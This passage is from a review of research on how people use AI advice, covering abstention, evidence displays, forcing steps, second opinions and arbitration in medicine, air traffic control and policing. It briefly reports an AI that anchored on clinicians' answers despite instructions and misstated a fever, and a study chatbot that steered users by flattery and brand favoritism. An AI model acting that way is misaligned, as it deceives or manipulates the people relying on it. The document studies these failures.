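In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Their 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and all the advice they received was sound. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The instructions said that the AI advised only when this was likely to help, but the researchers had picked the two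 decisions at random.

Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest switched in response to 53% of the advice if the AI had earlier withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had always given it. The other participants switched in response to 68% if the AI had withheld advice and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Confident people were therefore more willing to follow the AI after it had withheld advice, although its advice was no better than before.

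None of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad. Accepting the advice also often made no difference to the quality of the decision, because each question had two good answers, and in the last two decisions the AI recommended the other one to anyone who had already picked a good answer. An exploratory analysis suggests that the confident participants did accept more of the advice that would have improved their answers.

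The advice given to the comparison group may also explain part of the result. On two of the earlier decisions, its members received advice to choose one of two good options, even if they had already chosen the other. People who knew they had a good answer may have found this pointless and become less receptive. If so, part of the benefit came from avoiding unhelpful disagreements, which an AI could also do by recognizing that both answers were good.

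A plant that used an abstaining AI would need to show the operator when the AI was giving no advice. Wolczynski and colleagues did this with the message "No advice available." If that space on the screen were left blank, the operator could assume that the AI had found nothing wrong in the cases it was least able to judge.

### Access to the evidence

Reasons and warning lights leave the operator to judge the AI's output. A display can instead make it easier to look at the plant itself. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested the effect of easier checking in four experiments with 256 participants, who monitored product quality with the help of an alarm while doing other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group.

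In one experiment where participants could not check the alarms, most ignored many of them when half or fewer were real. Earlier research had found that many people in this position respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who knows that 30 of 100 alarms are real might respond to 30. If they choose at random, they will on average catch only 9 of the 30 real problems and respond to 21 false alarms.

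In the next experiment, participants could look up the raw data behind an alarm, but doing so took time from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms because they could check the doubtful ones. The benefit remained when checking took more work, but giving participants an additional task changed how they responded. This suggests that an operator's other duties can limit the value of a good display, as expected if checking takes time from those duties.

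Access to data can help operators tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bustamante with an alarm that was right only 18% of the time. Participants told true alarms from false ones better when they could see information about each alarm's validity. The raw data, unlike a persuasive explanation, looked different when the alarm was false.

The drawback is that operators may check everything. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that this reduces productivity, while ignoring alarms reduces safety. They studied alarms that indicate how likely a problem is, which could help operators decide where to look. In principle, therefore, a signal of doubt and access to evidence work well together. The plant operator could check the mechanical gauge when the light is amber and skip the trip when it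 is green, if green had proved reliable enough.

Operators must also understand the readings they check. In the space-capsule simulation, 16 students opened every reading they needed and still followed wrong advice. A display can help by showing what the readings imply for each possible action.

#### Showing the limits on every action

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) studied a display of this kind for air traffic control. When the controller selects an aircraft, a circle shows every speed and heading it could take. Triangles cover the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft. Automated advice that falls inside a triangle is unsafe, and the gaps between triangles show the safe alternatives.

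All 16 participants used this circle. They were students and staff at Delft University of Technology with no professional experience as controllers. Half of them also had the feature being tested, which let them click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft responsible for it, or point to an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

The feature was meant to expose bad data. In some scenarios, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind where the radar showed it. The display therefore drew its triangle in the wrong place, leaving a gap that looked safe but wasn't. Three of the four pieces of advice in the scenario were wrong as a result. A participant who looked only at the circle could make the same mistake as the automation, but one who matched the triangle to its aircraft could see that the two did not line up.

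In the more complex airspace, participants with the extra feature more often identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with its data, but it was not clear that they rejected more of the wrong advice. Many participants in both groups accepted advice as a first step towards steering the aircraft themselves, so the acceptance rate was a poor measure of what they had noticed. A workplace that used it to judge the display would have missed the improvement in diagnosis.

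The display also encouraged people to depart from sound advice. In the simpler airspace, participants with the extra feature agreed less with the advice whether or not there was a fault. In the scenarios without faults, participants across both groups gave about 55% more steering commands than necessary, although they had formally accepted most of the advice. This is understandable, because a picture of all the safe options makes it easy to find one you prefer to the one advised. Choosing a different option may do little harm if that option is equally safe, but it adds work and partly defeats the purpose of the advice.

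The feature appears to have made people better at diagnosing a fault and somewhat less inclined to go along with the automation, but both findings are tentative because each group had only eight people. How people used the display may matter as much as having it. Three of the eight with the feature worked out for themselves that the quickest check was to click on the triangles nearest the advised course, and two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong advice. The researchers had deliberately not taught this method, so training might have produced a larger benefit.

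An even smaller study, *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), compared two displays with nine trainee controllers. The trainees perceived and used the displays differently. They also accepted advice more often when it matched their own style, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

A display can also have the operator help gather the evidence. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two tools that gave the same correct advice. One tool gave the advice straight away, and the other first asked the student to enter the values of the symptoms. Students took more wrong actions with the tool that gave the advice straight away. Bad advice can't explain this difference. Perhaps students who had looked up the values understood the fault better and were more willing to act on the advice, or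 carried it out more accurately.

### A comparison of the two views

After the operator gives an answer, the AI can show it alongside its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built such a system from GPT-4 and tested it with 70 clinicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary medical references, then gave the AI the case and their answers.

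The AI was also supposed to write a comparison that listed each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the clinician, the AI or both), and the main points for and against it. Clinicians could then question the AI before submitting their final answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, then revised | 82% |
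| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the AI than clinicians did with ordinary references. Neither did better than the AI alone, although the trial included only 30 graded answers from the AI alone and could have missed a small difference. Because both groups had access to the comparison, the trial can't show how much it contributed. Clinicians might have gained just as much from reading the AI's diagnoses without it.

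Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial with the same cases, in which physicians using an ordinary chatbot did not clearly improve. Physicians without AI scored similarly in the two trials, as did the AI alone, so the custom system may well have made a difference. But about a third of the participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The custom system also ensured that every clinician gave the AI the full case, which may have mattered more than the comparison.

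The results also do not show that clinicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's output. Copying the AI without thinking would also have raised scores more often than it lowered them, because the AI was usually better. Separating the cases by whether the AI was right would show whether clinicians resisted its mistakes.

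Comparing the two views is informative only if they are independent, and in this system they sometimes weren't. The AI was instructed to ignore the clinician's answers when analyzing the case. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and only 3% of the time in the AI-first group. The AI had apparently anchored on the clinician's diagnoses, which would have hidden some real disagreements and made the AI's agreement look like independent support. A simple remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

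The AI also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where clinicians answered first. When the AI included one, it was useful only if it contained claims the clinician could check. One clinician noticed that the AI had reported a fever, although the temperature in the case notes was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The AI acknowledged the mistake. A vague statement that the symptoms "suggest infection" would have been much harder to challenge.

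### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a display that leaves out the recommendation and shows evidence for and against each hypothesis, so that the person draws the conclusion. Mishra and colleagues describe the underlying idea as treating an explanation as evidence for a person to weigh, whereas explanations usually support a conclusion the system has already reached.

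In the plant, such a display might look like this:

| Evidence | Sensor fault | Exchanger leak |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure curve has climbed for ten minutes | Consistent | Consistent |
| The mechanical gauge reads normal | For | Against |
| Nobody has taken a water sample | Clean water would count in favor | Contamination would count in favor |

The table gives the operator no verdict to anchor on. An operator who already believes that the sensor is at fault still sees the evidence for a leak, which should make a one-sided search less likely. The table also shows that a water sample could distinguish a leak from a sensor fault, while the pressure curve can't. An explanation that gives only the evidence for a leak would help the operator less in choosing what to check.

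In the intensive-care study by Morey and colleagues, described earlier, notes on the patient's data lost most of their influence once a prediction was on the screen. This supports Miller's concern that a verdict can lead people to give the evidence less weight, though the notes did not set out competing hypotheses.

The results of Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing several hypotheses is not enough. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses still gave that choice in most cases. However, the ranking was itself a recommendation, and each diagnosis came with only a short justification instead of evidence for and against it. Everett and colleagues included points for and against each diagnosis, but they also showed clinicians which ones the AI favored. None of these experiments tested the full proposal.

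A direct test would give people the same evidence with and without the AI's verdict, and record how often they reached the right answer when the verdict was right and when it was wrong. The test should include cases where the AI gets the evidence wrong. An AI that misreads the pressure curve could fill in the table incorrectly, and an operator who trusted the table would be no better off than one who trusted the verdict, so operators would still need access to the original readings.

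Leaving out the recommendation also deprives the operator of evidence. An operator who sees only the table doesn't know what the AI concluded, and so can't take its accuracy record into account. For the 98% accurate AI, that record was a better guide than the old gauge. Miller's proposal is therefore most promising where the AI is not much more accurate than the operator, or where the display can point to a check that nearly always settles the question.

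## Making the operator judge first or pause

Even with a good display, the operator can glance at "exchanger leak" and isolate the exchanger without checking anything. A forcing function is a step in the interface or workflow that makes the operator think or commit to a judgment before going on. In the arrangement described earlier, for example, the operator enters a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, so any conflict between the two is visible. Designers also interrupt quick acceptance by adding delays or requiring the operator to give a reason. Doctors used similar steps before AI, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

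| Step | In the plant | How an operator could get past it without investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The advice appears after the operator enters a diagnosis | Enter a guess, then keep it or copy the AI |
| Advice on request | The operator presses a button to see the advice | Press the button at once |
| Enforced wait | The advice appears after 30 seconds | Do something else for 30 seconds |
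| Partial explanation | The screen gives part of the reasoning and the operator works out the rest | Accept the advice without working out the rest |
| Written justification | The operator types a reason before acting | Type "agree with AI" |

None of these steps adds evidence. An operator who spends 30 seconds looking at the same pressure curve still doesn't know what the mechanical gauge reads. The pause helps if it leads the operator to notice something new or to go and check the gauge.

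### An experiment with meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps: judging first, advice on request and a 30-second wait. For each photographed meal, the 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The table compares people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately with people who went through one of the steps.

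| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three steps reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and their effects did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people who went through a step still did much worse than people without AI, and the steps hardly changed accuracy across all meals.

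The averages suggest why. When the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% if they went through a step. That loss of about 5 points on three quarters of the meals roughly cancels the gain of 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong. The 5 points are only an estimate, because they come from rounded, statistically adjusted averages.

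Participants in the experiment found the system more complex with a step. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use it often, they gave it an average of 3.62 with a step and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, says participants disliked the steps, but their average ratings were milder than that.

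Buçinca and colleagues also found that people caught more of the AI's errors in the conditions they liked and trusted less. They interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. However, participants gave their ratings after finishing the task, and someone who has just caught several errors has good reason to trust the AI less.

The benefit may also depend on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median and concluded that the steps mostly helped those who scored high. When the AI was wrong, the share of high scorers who made both choices correctly rose from 2% to 11%, while the share of low scorers rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the share who picked the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for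 low scorers. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people who dislike effortful thinking benefit less. Only the high scorers clearly preferred the system without the steps.

### Radiologists who judged first

A researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept such steps more willingly than consumers do. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues showed little sign of this. The eight who recorded their diagnoses before seeing the AI's scores found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the eleven who saw the scores from the start. They were also less inclined to think it sped up their work, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. With so few radiologists, the difference in usefulness could be due to chance.

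Recording a diagnosis made disagreements visible, but the radiologists rarely acted on them. They changed 70 of their 10,560 first judgments, equivalent to about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. When they had identified a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion from a colleague in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that saw the scores first. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. These differences are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they don't support the idea that a visible disagreement leads to an investigation.

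Keeping their own answers probably made these radiologists somewhat less accurate. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was 94% accurate and the group that judged first was 90% accurate. The group's final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. These rounded figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

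On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, the group that judged before seeing the AI's scores was less accurate when the AI was right (94% versus 96% for the group that saw the scores first) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% versus 62%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, seeing the scores first is better whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

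Other comparisons of the two orders also found little or no difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which judging first slightly improved predictions, and a 2021 experiment of Fogliato's that detected no difference. Order also made little difference to clinicians' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier.

### Defending the first answer

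An operator who has entered "sensor fault" may start to defend that diagnosis, because reversing it means reopening work that seemed finished. Reversing can also bring regret. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen and others in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversals led to better results.

Earlier research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when they haven't recorded their own answer. Lin et al. (2026) note in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgment, but mention one study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias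 in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice on triaging patients more when it matched their own judgment.

Some of this is reasonable, since advice that matches the operator's own judgment is more likely to be right. But recording a judgment adds no evidence for it, so it is a mistake for an operator to hold on to "sensor fault" more firmly because they typed it. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a judge-first procedure for accountants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, but warn that an accountant's initial error can become an anchor. They have not yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgments.

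Operators who are more attached to their first answer over-rely on the AI less but under-rely on it more. The plant's AI is 90% accurate and its operator is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 alarms they disagree 260 times, and the AI is right in 180 of those. Suppose that in these disagreements the operator follows 85% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice without a forcing step, and that having to judge first lowers those rates to 65% and 45%.

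| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing step | 56 | 27 | 897 |
| Operator judges first and defends the answer | 36 | 63 | 881 |
| Operator judges first and checks the gauge | 36 | 27 | 917 |

Judging first prevents 20 errors of over-reliance but adds 36 of under-reliance, so total accuracy falls. It would still look like a success in a study that reported only how often people followed wrong advice. The operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong is the same in the first two rows (d′ of about 0.5). In the third row, the gauge helps the operator reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, so accuracy rises.

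The loss in the second row depends on how often the AI is right. With these figures, judging first increases correct decisions only when the AI is right in less than 56% of disagreements. Earlier, the AI was right in 27% of disagreements over alarms that followed maintenance on the sensor. For those alarms, the same change in behavior would add 56 correct decisions per 1,000. A plant could therefore require operators to judge first only when an alarm follows sensor maintenance. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

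Whether the step is worthwhile also depends on how bad each error is. In the second row, it is still worthwhile if following wrong advice is more than 1.8 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials are less encouraging than the 2021 experiment. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had pointed out that nobody had yet explored how forcing steps might affect decisions in psychiatry. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with 373 participants. The interventions failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*. This isn't quite the same as failing to reduce over-reliance, because people might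 follow less of the AI's advice overall and still make decisions biased in the same direction.

#### Asking for a written response

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when people must respond to it. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. Without any intervention, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they went along with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates.

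With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from writing. It also measured how well people resisted manipulation, but not how often they followed good advice. The warning might have made them more suspicious of everything the chatbot recommended.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used structured questions instead. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group was asked to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group got no questions.

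None of the groups with questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group without questions. The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer than the group that considered changes, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions. But when they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group without questions. Because the raw and adjusted results conflict, the recommendation has little support. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful.

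Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to explain themselves when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This could make them look again, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so busy radiologists could become more likely to over-rely on the advice. Asking for a reason whenever the radiologist's first judgment conflicts with the advice, whichever one they finally choose, would avoid this imbalance.

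#### Leaving part of the work to the person

Partial explanations have a somewhat better record. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. An AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full ones worked better still, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The benefit may therefore have come from information that helped people check the answer rather than from having to fill in the gaps.

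Blanchard and colleagues summarize a 400-person trial that included a related design, in which the AI's advice implied the answer without stating it. The trial also tested a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. Participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Each design reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, as in the second row of the plant example. In some conditions, they became more confident after relying on the AI poorly.

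#### Waiting or contributing

A wait may be too short to help or long enough to annoy people. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier findings that people skim when there is too little friction and feel burdened when there is too much. But what people do during the wait may matter more than its length.

To separate the two, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) had 398 participants write an essay about the four-day workweek. In one group, the AI would write text for participants only after their own draft contained a position and an argument for it. In another, it would do so after the same delay, whatever they had written. Participants then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors.

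People who had to contribute first were about as accurate at spotting flawed passages as those who had only waited, but they were faster and better at identifying the type of error. Having to contribute may have made them more familiar with the material. But Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. The experiment also didn't test whether people changed their minds when an AI disagreed with them.

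### Requiring independent evidence for an arrest

Detroit police must follow a stricter rule, which requires new evidence instead of a pause. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after face-recognition software matched a blurry security image to his old driver's license photo. Williams, who was innocent, was one of at least three people they wrongly arrested after such a match. He sued, and the city settled in June 2024.

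Under the settlement, officers may not arrest someone based on a face-recognition match alone. They also may not go straight from a match to a photo lineup and then arrest the matched person because a witness picked them. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold the lineup.

The restriction on lineups matters because the software looks for people who resemble the person in the image. A witness may then pick the suspect because of the same resemblance, so the lineup is partly a second look at the same evidence, like a plant operator's rereading of the pressure curve. Evidence that the suspect's phone was near the shop, or that the suspect was at work across town, does not depend on the resemblance.

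The settlement also requires the police to audit earlier cases in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and it lets a federal court enforce the terms for four years. These provisions make it possible to check compliance, but they are not evidence that officers comply. Even when an audit shows that a case file contains other evidence against the suspect, it can't easily show whether the detective looked for evidence that might have cleared them.

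Prompting detectives to look for evidence against their theory may affect their plans more than their opinions. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, police professionals read a case after short prompts to focus on the evidence or to look for facts that would disprove their theory. The prompts did not directly reduce bias, but they led participants to propose more objective next steps. Those steps could clear an innocent suspect if detectives carried them out and acted on the results, but the study did not test this.

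## Sending the disagreement to another person or settling it by rule

Sometimes the operator has no decisive check to make, as may happen when the mechanical gauge is out of service and the laboratory is closed for the night. The plant could then have the operator phone a second engineer, who would choose between "sensor fault" and "exchanger leak". Sending a disagreement to one or more other people for the final decision is called arbitration. Or the plant could set a rule in advance, such as isolating the exchanger whenever the AI reports a leak, so that nobody has to settle the disagreement during the shift.

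### A second person breaks the tie

Berger and colleagues, who applied signal detection theory to AI advice, also tested a simple form of arbitration. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all three make their errors independently, the design is right with probability

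p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. The third covers cases where the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the second person sides with the AI. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the total is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. A majority vote among all three would give the same result, but here the second person has to judge only the 26% of cases in dispute.

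The design gets 7.2% of cases wrong. In 2% of all cases, the first person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so nobody checks it again. In the other 5.2%, the tie-breaker picks the wrong side.

In this example the tie-breaker settles 80% of disagreements correctly, while always siding with the AI would settle 69% correctly. The design beats the AI alone only if the tie-breaker does better than that 69%, and several changes to the example reverse the result:

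| Change to the example | Tie-break design | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 90% |
| The second person is right 95% of the time | 96.7% | 90% |
| The second person is right 65% of the time | 88.9% | 90% |
| The AI is right 98% of the time | 95.4% | 98% |
| The two people's errors have a correlation of 0.4 | 87.7% | 90% |

The case in the last row is a realistic worry because two engineers who trained together, look at the same pressure curve and remember the same faulty sensor will often make the same mistake. With these accuracies, the design performs worse than the AI alone once the correlation between the engineers' errors passes about 0.22.

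A second opinion is also worth less than a good check. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, a second opinion that raises the share of disagreements settled correctly from 69% to 80% is worth about $1,100 per disagreement, compared with about $2,600 for the water sample in the earlier example.

#### What happened in ten sets of data

Berger and colleagues tested the design on data from earlier experiments, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of a first and second person, and worked out what each pair would have decided. They then compared the pairs' results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

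The tie-break design was more accurate in all ten sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Across all of them the gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference came from how each approach settled disagreements:

| Who settled the disagreement | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person who had received the advice | 34% | 80% |
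| An independent tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. The people who received its advice settled about 52% of them correctly. The tie-breakers settled about 62% correctly, no better than if they had always sided with the AI.

These rates also imply that tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.5 compared with 0.4 for people who received advice. The two groups differed more in bias, which was 0.6 for people who received advice and −0.3 for tie-breakers. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Getting people to follow more advice might have produced much of the same gain. These comparisons are rough because they use averages across very different tasks. In four of the ten sets, different people had worked with and without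 AI, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate how often advice changed someone's mind.

The tie-breakers judged each case before anyone paired their answers with other people's, so none of them knew they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker who knows that a case is in dispute might examine it more carefully, but one who also knows that a colleague said "sensor fault" might side with the colleague. A plant could tell the second engineer that there is a disagreement without saying who holds which view.

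#### Cost and the choice of tie-breaker

The design needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and its results depended heavily on how accurate that person was. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided participants into thirds by accuracy. The design beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the top third, with the largest gains for the least accurate first judges, but did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. Since most cases never reach the second person, a workplace can reserve its most accurate people for that role.

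The design did worst at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. It still scored 6.6 points higher than plain AI advice, but 6.0 points lower than advice that stated the AI's accuracy. When people do barely better than chance, telling them how accurate the AI is can help more than asking another person. Berger and colleagues also compared the design with 16 versions of AI support that included explanations or accuracy figures. It did better than 11, about the same as two and worse than three, all three in the hotel-review task.

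### Arbitration in British breast screening

Two readers examine every mammogram in the British breast-screening program, and a further review settles disagreements about whether to recall a woman for more tests. Replacing one of the readers with AI could save work. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the past records of 50,000 women from two London centers, and analyzed 45,602 after exclusions.

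One arm of the study used the recall decisions of the two original readers. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. One center sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case in which at least one reader wanted a recall. The pairs saw the current mammogram, the previous one if there was one, the human readers' notes and any marks the AI had made, but not how suspicious the AI had rated each mark.

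Because a recall leads to further tests, the pairs were in effect deciding whether to investigate. The records covered 39 months after each screening, so the researchers could compare those decisions with later diagnoses. In the table, a woman counts as recalled in the figures before arbitration if either reader recalled her.

| | Two human readers, before → after arbitration | One reader and AI, before → after arbitration |
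|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer who were not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |
| Recalled, among women whose cancer came to light at that screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Recalled, among women diagnosed between screenings | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Recalled, among women diagnosed at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was about as accurate as the arm with two human readers. It needed 53% more arbitrations, but total reading time fell by about 40%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. However, arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in flagging cancers early.

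#### Whether the overruled recalls were mistakes

The pairs overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer at the time or received a diagnosis within the 39 months. Thirteen of these cancers were found at that screening, 28 before the next one and 52 at the next one. The pairs also overruled the AI's recall of 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so about 4% of the women whose recall they overruled had cancer or later developed it. ScreenTrustCAD has not yet reported the equivalent figure for the AI flags that its readers dismissed.

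Where the AI placed its marks affects how many of the 93 decisions look like mistakes. The researchers could check this for 84 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, a reader who examined the marked spot and found it harmless may have been right about that spot. The AI had recommended the right action, but nothing it showed the readers pointed to the cancer. Further tests might have found the cancer anyway.

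The 24 cases in the first row are more likely to be mistakes, but even in those the cancer may have been too faint to recognize at the time. Readers also had access to earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. One was available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. A spot that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, though a slow-growing tumor can also look unchanged.

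If the pairs had accepted all 2,400 of these recalls, they would have sent about 25 women without cancer for tests for every woman with cancer. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, the ratio was 4 to 1. By that standard, overruling all of these recalls was reasonable. To do better, the readers would have needed a way to pick out the 93 women with cancer, but they had no scores showing which marks the AI rated most suspicious. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying such scores and reducing the number of false marks.

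The 13 cancers found at the original screening are the clearest mistakes, because the original readers had ordered tests on the evidence available at the time. These mistakes were not necessarily due to distrust of AI, since arbitration also dismissed about 7% of such cancers in the arm with two human readers.

### A second opinion for the operator to weigh

Arbitration takes the final decision away from the operator. The plant could instead show the operator a colleague's opinion beside the AI's advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,280 online participants, who judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. An AI advised them on every review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answers of another person, who had judged the reviews without AI.

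Participants who always saw a second opinion followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. In the first experiment, their accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and rejected right advice 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, those changes would lower accuracy by between 1 and 2 points. They would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

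Participants relied less on the AI when the second opinion contradicted it, but how much a contradiction should have counted depended on who gave the opinion. The people who agreed with the AI most had done so on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong. When one of them disagreed, the chance that the AI was right fell from 75% to 57%. The people who agreed with the AI least were right on only about 42% of the reviews, so their disagreement lowered the chance only to 74%. Participants could not have known this because they had no record of either group's accuracy. In both cases the AI was still more likely to be right than wrong, so a contradiction alone justified rereading the review but not rejecting the advice.

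In the second experiment, telling some participants that the second opinion came from another AI made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the first opinion.

In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. The button still increased under-reliance, and most people never used it. Lu and colleagues looked at 31 people who had clicked it at least once and whose second opinions came from the group that usually agreed with the AI. Compared with similar people who had no button, they followed 47% of the wrong advice instead of 61%, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Their accuracy was 73% instead of 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

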